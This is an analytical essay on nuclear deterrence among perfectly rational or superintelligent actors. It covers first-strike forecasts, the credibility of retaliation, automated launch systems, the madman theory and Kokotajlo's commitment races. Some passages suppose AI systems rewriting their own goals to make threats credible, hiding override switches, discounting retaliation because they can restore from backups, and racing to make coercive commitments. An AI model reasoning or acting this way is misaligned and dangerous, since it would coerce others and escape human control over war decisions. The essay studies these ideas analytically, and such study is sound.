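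Forecasts of who will be able to strike first could have a similar effect. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001), a paper from the US weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, models two equal, moderately aggressive powers. In one case, a country's cost is 0.33 if it strikes first and 0.74 if it is struck first. Leaving its rival alone has a cost of 0.38, because the country gives up its aims. Each country would like to strike first but does not know whether it will get the chance. At even odds, the expected cost of a conflict is about 0.54 for each, so both prefer peace. A country would want a conflict only if its chance of striking first were above 88 per cent. If a forecasting model could predict which country would be ready first, that country would have a reason to start a crisis.

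### When both sides expect to win

Wars also start because both sides are too optimistic, and accurate forecasts could prevent some of these. In an example from Fearon, two states are dividing $100, and either can fight for the whole sum, which would cost each side $20. If both know that their chances are even, war is worth $30 to each (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Bargaining fails in this example once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 per cent. If both learned the true odds, they could again find a split that each preferred to war.

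Fearon argues that rational states with the same information should agree about the odds. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who made this argument about rational people in general. Military analysts often disagree because war is complicated, but Fearon treats this as a limit on their reasoning, and a superintelligence would largely overcome that limit. Rational states would still disagree if each had secrets. Harsanyi's argument also assumes that people start from the same beliefs before seeing any evidence, which might not be true of two separately built AI systems.

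Secrets contributed to the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked immediately. Japan had a much better intelligence service in the region, and it knew how far a decade of reforms had improved its untested army. During 1903 it repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar made no real concessions because he did not think Japan would dare to fight. If Russia put its own chances at 95 per cent, the two estimates added up to 145 per cent, just too much for a bargain in the $100 example.

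Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But Japan could not correct Russia's mistake by claiming to be strong, because a weak Japan would have claimed the same, and revealing its plan of attack might have spoiled the plan.

An AI model that found Blue's missile launchers would put Red in a similar position. Red could prove its ability by telling Blue where one launcher was hidden, but Blue would then move the rest and change how it hid them. Red could use cryptography to prove that it knew the locations without revealing them or its method, but Blue would still learn that it needed better hiding places. Red might therefore keep its ability secret and demand concessions that Blue, still confident in its deterrent, would refuse.

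Even with a military forecast, neither side would know how much its rival cared about the dispute. Fearon shows that states can also fight by mistake when they agree about who would win. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders gave the warning little weight because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. A superintelligence might be better at judging a rival's intentions, but a superintelligent rival might also be better at hiding them.

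Accurate forecasts are therefore most likely to prevent war if both sides have them and trust them. If only one side does, the forecast is another secret like those that made the war of 1904 hard to avoid.

### Could AI make a disarming strike reliable?

Precise forecasts are dangerous only if a strike could succeed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that AI would probably not make a first strike reliable enough. The attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, disable the command system before it can send orders, or shoot down whatever survives.

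Submarines are the hardest targets to find. AI might help by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar images of the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface. But seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a first strike that missed even one submarine could fail. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy often tracked Soviet submarines well, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

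AI is more likely to help find mobile launchers, because militaries already have more satellite images than their analysts can examine. An attacker would not need exact positions if AI could narrow the search to an area small enough to bomb. Command networks may be vulnerable to cyberattack, but an attacker can't test its software on the real network without risking discovery. It would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the rival's secrets.

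Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A superintelligent decision-maker might judge the report better, but it would also lack the usual evidence that a forecaster is reliable. That evidence is a record of being right about similar events, and there has never been an attack of this kind.

Analysts also disagree about how complete a strike has to be. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, notes in her summary that the stakes would be unchanged even if a strike were 95 per cent effective. In the example with 300 missiles, 15 would survive. Most academics consider this a failure, according to Winter-Levy. But American policy has long aimed to limit damage if deterrence fails, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that thinks this way could find a forecast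 of 95 per cent effectiveness tempting in a crisis, even if it was confident some missiles would survive.

Defences could intercept some of the surviving missiles. If 15 missiles remained and Red had an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would stop them all about 21 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance for each, it would stop them all about 86 per cent of the time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, suggests that an attacker might disrupt the rival's command system for minutes or hours, use the time to hunt for missing weapons, and then intercept what was left. It considers this combination more plausible than a perfect first strike. It concludes that a country with a large enough lead in AI could probably disarm a rival, but not with enough certainty to justify the risk.

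By this reasoning, a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a country time. China could use the time to improve its forces because it has its own AI industry. According to the essay, Russia, which lacks one, would fall so far behind economically that it might collapse politically without being attacked. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and would be easier to disarm.

A reader of the essay objected that an AI system might not fear retaliation as people do, because it could restore itself from backups after the war. The writer agreed that an actor that cared mainly about the distant future would need a smaller advantage before it attacked. If such an actor lost only 10 units from retaliation instead of 1,000, and still gained 10 from success, it would need only a 50 per cent chance of success. The favourable forecast of 74 per cent would then be enough for it to attack even in quiet times.

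*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most direct case that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Pimpale thinks disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first, but the advantage would reverse if AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million. He expects AI to make tenfold savings possible by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands.

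Pimpale's own figures suggest that tenfold savings would be difficult. At two American rocket companies he examined, research and administration made up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Any further savings would have to come from cheaper production, which also involves materials and physical labour. Pimpale replies that many parts are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. For example, a device for orienting satellites sells for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Even if he is right about costs, cheap weapons would not make the outcome of a first strike certain, because a country could practise tracking submarines in peacetime but not destroying them all at once.

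### A target that adapts

The rival's response is probably the hardest thing to forecast. In the attack that Bunn and Tsipis studied, the United States would have had almost 30 minutes between the first warning and the explosions over its silos. It had renounced launch on warning, but a Soviet planner could not have counted on it to leave its missiles in place.

Blue can also deliberately make its behaviour unpredictable. Suppose that Red knows where all 300 launchers are and its weapons never fail, but Blue moves its launchers at random. If each launcher has a 1 per cent chance of driving out of range before Red's warhead arrives, Red's chance of destroying them all is again only 5 per cent. To improve its chances, Red would need faster weapons, larger explosions or the ability to redirect warheads in flight, because more intelligence would not help it predict a truly random move.

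Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* puts this contest at the centre of nuclear strategy. Military leaders have often promised to see everything on the battlefield. Lin recounts that in 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted it would be possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". Geist doubts that more data will make this possible. Lin suggests that approximate answers are often good enough in battle, but they are much less useful for a disarming strike, because a system that found 95 per cent of 300 launchers would still miss 15.

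Lin also finds it absurd to expect nuclear powers to let their forces become vulnerable without responding. When missile defences appeared, countries put several warheads and decoys on each missile. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it and flew lower. Geist expects states to protect themselves by "impairing their adversaries' situational awareness", a phrase Insight Turkey quotes from the book. Blue could also use AI forecasts to protect itself, by simulating attacks on its own forces and correcting the weaknesses it found.

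Adaptation protects Blue only if it happens in time. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves an attacker's abilities faster than its rivals can respond. Blue would see Red building thousands of satellites or interceptors and would have years to react. But if Red used better software to analyse data it already had, Blue might not notice. Its institutions would slow Red down, because governments take time to test new systems and change their plans, especially when a mistake could be fatal. No one knows how long they would take, and Winter-Levy expects it to vary greatly between states and leaders.

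Blue's precautions could make war more likely. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and commanders with authority to fire on their own might do so by mistake. Pimpale expects states would rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believed AI might expose their forces, even before anyone had built such systems. If so, Red's improving forecasts would give it more reason to fear an attack by Blue, and Red would be willing to strike first at worse odds.

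## Would a perfectly rational actor retaliate?

Weapons that survive a first strike deter an attacker only if the attacker thinks their owner would use them. But retaliation can't undo the attack, so a perfectly rational victim might see no reason to retaliate, and a perfectly rational attacker would know this.

### A threat that rationality defeats

Suppose Red moves first and either waits or attacks. If Red attacks, Blue either retaliates or holds back. Neither country cares about revenge, and they value the outcomes like this:

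| Outcome | Value to Red | Value to Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red waits | 0 | 0 |
| Red attacks and Blue holds back | 10 | −1,000 |
| Red attacks and Blue retaliates | −1,000 | −1,010 |

Retaliating after an attack would lower Blue's payoff from −1,000 to −1,010, because it would spread fallout and slow the world's recovery. Blue therefore holds back. Red can work this out before it moves, so it attacks, even though Blue has enough weapons to devastate Red in return.

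Blue's threat fails because Blue is rational and Red knows it. If Blue were known to retaliate in blind fury, Red would wait and Blue would lose nothing.

The game has another equilibrium, in which Blue plans to retaliate and Red waits. Neither country could then gain by changing its plan alone. But if Red did attack, Blue would not carry out its plan. Game theorists usually rule out such equilibria by requiring an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, which means that each player's plan must still be its best choice at every point where it might have to act. Only the equilibrium in which Red attacks and Blue holds back meets this requirement.

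The result depends on Blue's goals. If punishing Red were worth 20 to Blue, retaliating would be worth −990 and the threat would be credible. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon mentions a stricter idea of rationality that rules out senseless revenge as a goal. Expected-utility theory has no such rule, so a vengeful machine could be perfectly rational. It would deter Red only if Red knew it was vengeful.

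The result also depends on Blue knowing that retaliation is useless. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis thought no real leader could know this. After a large attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left or how many missiles the enemy still had. A counterattack might destroy those missiles or stop the war, though it might also provoke a further attack. If Blue saw a 2 per cent chance that retaliating would save something worth 600, it would gain 12 on average, more than the 10 it would lose by retaliating. Lewis believed that a threat to launch only useful counterattacks was frightening enough to deter an attack.

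His answer relies on ignorance, but a superintelligence whose sensors survived might soon learn that there was nothing left to save. If Red could foresee that, Blue's threat would fail again.

### Right to intend, wrong to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka studied a moral version of the problem. He imagined a nation that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. Bluffing is unlikely to work because the rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and the harm threatened is similar to or less than the harm it would prevent. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would clearly be wrong.

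Kavka concluded that the nation would be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to carry it out. This contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend a wrong act. He thought the belief was reasonable in ordinary cases, where an intention matters mainly because of the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the nation never has occasion to act on it.

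Kavka also concluded that a rational and morally good agent could not form the intention to retaliate, however much good forming it would do. The agent can pledge to retaliate, but it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to. Kavka later illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle that the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) retells in *Assure and Threaten*. A wealthy scholar will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm, and nobody has to drink it to get the money. In Kavka's view, a rational person can't sincerely intend to drink it, because they know at midnight that they will have no reason to do so in the morning.

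The agent might get around this by changing its own values until it was willing to retaliate, which Kavka called self-corruption. He compared the altered self to two other kinds of "retaliation-agent": people with a strong wish to punish the attack, and machines programmed to respond automatically. An AI system might find it easier than a person to rewrite its own goals, but a rival would have to consider that it might also find it easier to change them back.

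### Should a rational actor carry out its threats?

In 1984 Gauthier argued that the rational agent doesn't need to corrupt itself. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier reasoned that if forming an intention maximises expected utility, the intention is rational, and therefore so is carrying it out.

Suppose Blue faces a 50 per cent chance of attack if it would not retaliate, but only a 1 per cent chance if it sincerely intends to. The intention reduces Blue's expected loss from 500 (0.5 × 1,000) to about 10 (0.01 × 1,010). By Gauthier's 1984 argument, Blue should adopt the intention and carry it out if Red attacks anyway.

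Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, and the first can be rational even when the second is not. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if something guarantees in advance that Blue will retaliate. Otherwise Red has no reason to believe the threat, and the chance of attack does not fall to 1 per cent.

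Gauthier himself gave up the argument in 1994. He had come to think that when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was a mistake. Carrying it out would leave Blue at −1,010, which is worse than if it had made no threat and Red had attacked. He contrasted this with a farmer who promises to help a neighbour harvest next week in return for help this week. After receiving the help, the farmer would gain by breaking the promise. Gauthier thought it rational to keep it, because the farmer would still be better off than if he had never made it, whereas a failed threat has brought no comparable benefit.

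Gauthier did allow that a policy of making threats could be rational. Suppose a firm gains 5 whenever a threat stops a competitor from cutting prices, and loses 20 whenever it has to carry one out. After nine successes and one failure, it is still 25 ahead, so it can rationally carry out the tenth threat as part of the policy. But a nuclear power could not make up the loss from carrying out an "apocalyptic threat", one that would bring utter disaster on whoever carried it out. Gauthier concluded that no rational agent could knowingly and sincerely make such a threat. He also suggested that threats of any kind might be irrational in a world of fully rational people.

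Gauthier's later view is closer to the usual definition of perfect rationality, under which an agent chooses the best act given what it knows at the time. He acknowledged that such an agent might be unable to make the one threat that would save it.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling described a kind of threat that does not require anyone to decide to retaliate. Blue takes a step that creates a risk of nuclear war, and neither country fully controls whether war follows. Schelling summed up the threat as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

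His simplest example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe it. But if the one making the threat starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other will take him more seriously.

A country can use the same idea to protect something that is not worth a nuclear war. Suppose Red occupies a province worth 10 to Red and 30 to Blue, and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for each country. Blue would not deliberately start a nuclear war over the province, but it might send troops despite a 2 per cent chance that the fighting escalates to one. Blue's expected loss from that risk is 20, less than the province is worth to it. If Red stays, its expected payoff is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so it does better to withdraw.

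Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery. Someone on it might fall despite every effort not to, and drag down the rival roped to him. The danger comes from false alarms, mechanical failures, panic, misunderstandings and subordinates acting on their own. He also thought even a well-run government is unpredictable in a crisis, because its decisions may depend on who is in the room and which studies are ready.

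If neither country could lose control, this threat would disappear. Red would know that Blue would always stop short of nuclear war, so Red could stay in the province and keep its gain of 10. In a paper on the psychology of nuclear brinkmanship, Pauly and McDermott argue that nuclear threats can be credible because human emotions are unpredictable. Perfectly rational actors would lack that source of credibility.

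Some risk would remain because perfect reasoners could still suffer hardware failures or receive false signals, but it might be too small to influence a rival. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, staying in the province would still be worth about 9 to Red.

How much human leaders lose control is also uncertain. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who observed that the theory of inadvertent war relies to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of the crisis of July 1914. If leaders usually keep control, Schelling's threat has always been weaker than he thought, and perfect reasoners would lose less by doing without it.

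A perfectly rational Blue could create the risk artificially. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a nuclear war if a certain number comes up. The box keeps running until Red complies. A low probability works best because it gives Red time to act. The cumulative chance of war takes 69 days to reach 50 per cent if the daily risk is 1 per cent, but just over three days if it is 20 per cent.

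Because the launch depends on chance, the expected harm from each spin is small, and Blue might be willing to allow one more each day. But if the launch number came up, a rational Blue would want to cancel the launch. The box is therefore credible only if Blue has already given up the ability to intervene.

### Binding oneself in advance

Blue can bind itself by giving the decision to someone else. Schelling noted that governments considered putting nuclear weapons in European hands partly because European leaders might be more resolute than American ones in some crises. More generally, he thought it could be rational to choose irrational agents, such as the thugs and sadists whom criminals employ to collect extortion money. But such agents may also act when the principal would not want them to.

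Another way to commit to retaliation is to let a machine decide. A fully automatic system could retaliate even if everyone in the government was dead or had changed their minds. The Soviet Perimeter system still needed a person in a bunker to launch the missiles.

It would deter only a rival that believed in it. Suppose Blue showed Red the program that controlled its missiles, and the program called for retaliation after any nuclear attack. Red would need to establish several things:

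- The program it had inspected was the one that actually controlled the missiles.
- The program would still order retaliation after an attack had destroyed many of its sensors and computers.
- Nobody in Blue's government, and no other program, could override or rewrite it after an attack.
- It would not mistake a false alarm for an attack. Otherwise Red would have a new reason to strike first.

Red could check the first point only with access to the weapons, and that access might also reveal how to disable them. The third is probably the hardest to establish, because Red would have to rule out an off switch hidden anywhere in Blue's forces. A superintelligent Blue might be very good at hiding one, and Red would know that Blue would want to use it after an attack.

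The second point also conflicts with the fourth. A short rule, such as "retaliate if ten sensors report explosions", is easy to inspect but easy to fool. An AI system that weighs all the evidence might be harder to fool, but Red could not test it in every situation.

Both sides might also bind themselves. Schelling discussed striking Japanese railway workers who sat on the tracks to stop trains. He suggested that a driver could set the train moving slowly, climb down where everyone could see him, and get back on after the strikers had moved. The strikers could defeat this by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if the driver knew before he left the train. If each side commits itself without knowing that the other has done so, they get the disaster both wanted to avoid. Two machines that could commit themselves within seconds would have the same problem, unless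 each could inspect the other first.

### Do people believe automated threats more?

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, humans keep control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system will launch them automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and the second adds that the automated system is on.

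Each member of the public read one version, while the members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the other one:

| | First public survey | Second public survey | British MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39 per cent for both) |
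| Support for using force despite the threat | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the non-automated one. That survey told people whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second survey left this out because a real system might include an override. That omission may be why it found a weaker effect on support for using force.

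The MPs thought Russia was equally likely to carry out either threat, but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this may be because MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated system, or because they thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The first explanation would not apply to a perfectly rational actor. If two threats carry the same overall probability of the same disaster, it treats them alike, however uncertain it is about how that probability arises.

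The experiments are fairly good evidence that automation can make a threat more credible to the British public, at least in a hypothetical scenario. They are weaker evidence about leaders, because the sample of MPs was small and few MPs are nuclear experts. Respondents also did not have to judge whether the system was real, which is the main difficulty in committing oneself in advance. The threat was meant to protect an invasion, so the results bear only indirectly on whether a country would retaliate after a nuclear attack. They do suggest that aggressors, as well as defenders, could benefit from automation, which would add to any pressure to automate for speed.

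### When a small chance is enough

Blue may not need to make retaliation certain. As in the earlier arithmetic for Waltz's argument, a chance of about 1 per cent is enough to deter Red when Red stands to gain 10 or lose 1,000. The chance would have to be higher in a crisis, when Red also fears an attack by Blue. Even if Blue would almost certainly hold back, some chance of retaliation could remain because of a hidden automatic system, a vengeful officer, or a belief in Blue's government that a counterattack might still save something.

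Lewis thought this kind of uncertainty makes deterrence easy for a country with a large arsenal. He was following McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, who called it existential deterrence. This is probably the most convincing answer to the credibility problem, because Blue doesn't have to form an impossible intention or prove that it has bound itself.

Uncertainty would protect Blue less if Red could predict Blue's behaviour well. If Red learned enough about Blue's leaders and machines to lower its estimate of the chance of retaliation to 0.5 per cent, attacking would be worth about 5 to Red, so it would attack. A rational Blue therefore has a reason to keep some of its decision-making secret, or perhaps to seem less rational than it is.

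## Does it pay to seem irrational?

A government that might do something mad can make threats that nobody would believe from a calm one. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn used the phrase "rationality of irrationality" for tactics that gain a rational advantage from irrational conduct, or from making others expect it (reprinted in John Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010).

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and a driver who swerves alone is humiliated. Here are Red's payoffs, with invented numbers. Blue's payoffs mirror them.

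| | Blue swerves | Blue drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Red swerves | 0 | −10 |
| Red drives straight | 10 | −1,000 |

In the game of chicken, each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and perfect rationality does not determine which driver swerves.

If q is the chance that Blue will drive straight, Red can expect −10q from swerving and 10(1 − q) − 1,000q from driving straight. Swerving is better whenever q is above 0.01. Blue can therefore make Red swerve by persuading it that there is more than a 1 per cent chance that Blue can't or won't, even if Red doesn't believe that Blue is mad. An article in the New Statesman mentions two ways to do this, feigning drunkenness and throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

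Neither trick works if both drivers use it. If both pretend to be drunk and each believes the other, both swerve and neither gains anything. If each sees through the other's act and expects the other to swerve, they crash. They also crash if both throw out their steering wheels, even though each would then rather swerve.

### From Schelling to Nixon

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling called it a paradox of deterrence that seeming fully rational is not always an advantage. One of his examples was an anarchist fanatic whose threat to kill himself along with everyone nearby is believable. But he had also observed in 1960 that threats often cannot control madmen. A country that seems mad gives its rival a reason to concede, but also a reason to doubt that the country can be deterred.

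Ellsberg gave two lectures on the subject in March 1959. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, he listed four ways to make a costly threat believable:

- bind oneself irrevocably
- put up something that one would forfeit by backing down
- leave the victim unsure what it would be rational to do
- appear irrational or, like Hitler, be irrational

Ellsberg's other lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", distinguished two kinds of madness that can help a blackmailer, as the political scientist Roseanne McManus recounts in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019). The blackmailer can be unpredictable, so that he seems "at least 1% likely to do anything", or he can be consistent and calculating but have strange values, such as not caring about the losses a war would bring. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant to warn Americans about how their adversaries might behave, not to recommend the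 strategy.

Kahn thought that a leader who could convince others he was mad would have a strong bargaining position, especially with thermonuclear weapons. But he believed that only a totalitarian state could use the strategy, because a democracy with democratic allies has to look prudent. He also warned against seeming "trigger-happy". He wrote that almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed it might attack if it believed it was pre-empting an American strike.

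President Richard Nixon nevertheless tried it. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, whom McManus quotes, Nixon wanted North Vietnam to hear that he was obsessed with communism and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. He expected the country's leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be in Paris within two days, "begging for peace". In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert. Sagan and Suri interpret this in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* as a signal to Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war.

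The war went on for years, and the alert did not go as Nixon had ordered. Sagan and Suri found that officials resisted, ignored or only partly carried out some of his orders, while commanders carried out others more vigorously than he intended because it suited their organisations. Soviet observers therefore saw both the president's signal and the military's own preferences. A single AI system in full control of its forces could send a more exact signal, but its display of madness might look calculated if it were too well organised.

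Nixon's purpose is not entirely certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was not told the reason for the alert. State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not explain it conclusively. If senior American officials didn't understand the signal, Soviet leaders could easily have missed it.

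President Trump has been more open about using unpredictability as a bargaining tactic. Seitz and Talmadge (2020) describe him as pursuing a "madman" approach, and an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), interprets his Iran policy the same way. But a leader who praises the tactic openly gives rivals a reason to think he is acting.

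### Which kinds of madness help?

McManus argues that the effect depends on what kind of madness a rival perceives. She sorts cases by whether a leader seems to calculate rationally from extreme preferences or to act without weighing the consequences, and by whether this applies to certain situations or to everything:

| | Extreme preferences | Acts without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| In certain situations | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
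| In everything | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan) |

Coercion requires a believable threat to hurt the victim if it refuses and a believable promise to leave it alone if it complies. A leader who seems fanatical about one province can offer both, but one who seems fanatical about everything will probably make another demand later, so the victim may prefer to fight before that leader grows stronger. Complying also brings little safety if the leader attacks on a whim.

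In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately called Hitler "half mad", but after meeting him, he told his cabinet that Hitler showed no signs of insanity. McManus argues that British officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences about uniting Germans, and gave way partly because they believed or hoped that he was extreme only on that issue. The next year showed that they were wrong, but the perception helped Hitler at the time. McManus chose the four cases to illustrate a theory and acknowledges that they can only show it is plausible. Other factors also influenced each outcome.

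The left-hand column of the table matters most for perfectly rational actors, because an actor can be perfectly rational and still have extreme preferences. A superintelligence that cared enormously about one thing and little about the losses from war would have this bargaining advantage without pretending. The same trait would be a handicap if its rivals thought it wanted everything.

McManus also tested the madman theory statistically. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019) measures leaders' reputations for madness from news reports and compares them with records of military disputes. In one analysis of 62,384 observations of pairs of countries, leaders with a slight reputation for madness were about 1.4 times as likely to be targeted as leaders with none, and a strong reputation had a much larger effect. A reputation for madness was therefore associated with weaker deterrence.

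The other analysis covers 759 disputes, in 42 per cent of which the target responded with military action of its own. Targets were more likely to do so if the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation for madness made a military response less likely, but only if that leader's country had less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. This last result comes from a correction that McManus published in 2020 after finding an error in how she had coded relative power.

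These findings are correlations, and journalists may call a leader mad because other governments are already hostile to him. McManus reduced this problem by using reputations from the year before and controlling for recent disputes, but could not eliminate it. Most of the disputes also had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The harm to general deterrence is the better-supported finding, because strong reputations for madness showed it in nearly all of her alternative tests. The benefit for weaker countries is more tentative.

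### Why a calm actor might imitate a reckless one

Suppose Red demands something that Blue values at 10. If Blue refuses, a calm Red will back down and Blue will lose nothing, but a reckless Red will start a war in which Blue loses 1,000. Blue thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Red is reckless.

Blue would always concede if only reckless countries made such demands. That gives a calm Red a reason to make the demand too. If every calm Red does so, Blue learns nothing from the demand, and its estimate of the chance that Red is reckless stays at 2 per cent. But Blue would still lose 20 on average by refusing (0.02 × 1,000), so it concedes, although Red is 98 per cent likely to be bluffing.

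The bluff is less reliable if recklessness is rarer. If the chance that Red is reckless were 0.5 per cent and every calm Red made the demand, Blue would lose only 5 on average by refusing, so it would refuse. A demand would persuade Blue to concede only if calm Reds made it less than about half the time. After a demand, Blue would then put the chance that Red is reckless at 1 per cent or more, which is high enough to make conceding worthwhile.

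A rational leader may even fight to keep seeming irrational. If Red loses 30 in a small clash but five later rivals each concede 10 as a result, Red comes out 20 ahead. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) models a dispute that can end in peace, limited war or total war. If both leaders are rational and this is common knowledge, the only equilibrium outcome is peace. If one leader thinks the other might be crazy, the other may have an incentive to act crazy, and limited war can follow even when both are rational. In this model, perfect rationality on both sides guarantees peace only if each side is also sure that the other is rational.

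A reputation for recklessness can also provoke an attack. Suppose Blue thinks a reckless Red might attack it without provocation. Blue's forces are exposed, so it prefers to strike first if it sees more than a 5 per cent chance of being attacked. If Blue treats the chance that Red is reckless as the chance of an attack, Red needs to keep Blue's estimate above the 1 per cent at which Blue concedes but below the 5 per cent at which it strikes. If Blue's threshold for striking first were 0.5 per cent, any reputation strong enough to win the concession would also lead Blue to strike.

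### If rivals can read each other's reasoning

Superintelligent rivals might be able to inspect each other's reasoning. If Blue could read all of Red's plans, it would find that Red meant to back down, and Red's pretence of irrationality would fail.

Partial inspection could have the opposite effect. Suppose Blue's inspection exposes nine in ten of the calm countries that pretend to be reckless, and never mistakes a reckless country for a calm one. If every calm Red pretends, the chance that a Red that passes the inspection is reckless rises from 2 to 17 per cent (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1)). Inspection would catch most pretenders but make the rest far more convincing. If its own forces were vulnerable, Blue might now strike first.

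Perfect inspection would make bluffs useless, but Red could still make itself truly reckless. It could change its goals so that it preferred war to backing down, or it could act before Blue to remove its own ability to back down. Such commitments would be more valuable under perfect inspection because Blue could see that they were real.

Daniel Kokotajlo described the resulting danger in a 2019 online essay, *The Commitment Races problem*. It concerns agents that choose acts only for their expected consequences, however the situation came about. A perfectly rational actor with no interest in revenge or fairness fits this description. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and give in to believable threats themselves unless doing so would harm their reputation too much. An agent that commits first can therefore control those that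 commit later, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

Blue gives way only if it learns of Red's commitment before making its own, so "first" refers to what Blue knows when it decides, not to clock time. If each side commits without knowing that the other has, disaster follows, as with Schelling's train driver and the strikers on the tracks.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the two systems, Red and Blue, are dividing 100 units of territory, each worth 1 to either side, but Blue can use at most 60. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Red 62.5 and Blue 37.5,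 which is 62.5 per cent of the most each could get. If Blue insists on the Nash solution and Red on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they demand 112.5 units in total. Each then regards the other as a bully, and both are committed to fight.

### Can they avoid the race?

One objection is that superintelligent systems would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that they would be under pressure to commit early, and might do so before thinking the problem through. Devastating threats are rare in human societies, but he argues that an AI could bind itself more easily, by altering its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against. He doesn't think disaster is the default outcome, and isn't certain that the problem is big. The argument also applies less well to nuclear forces than to software, because building an automatic launch system would take a state time, and its rival might notice and negotiate.

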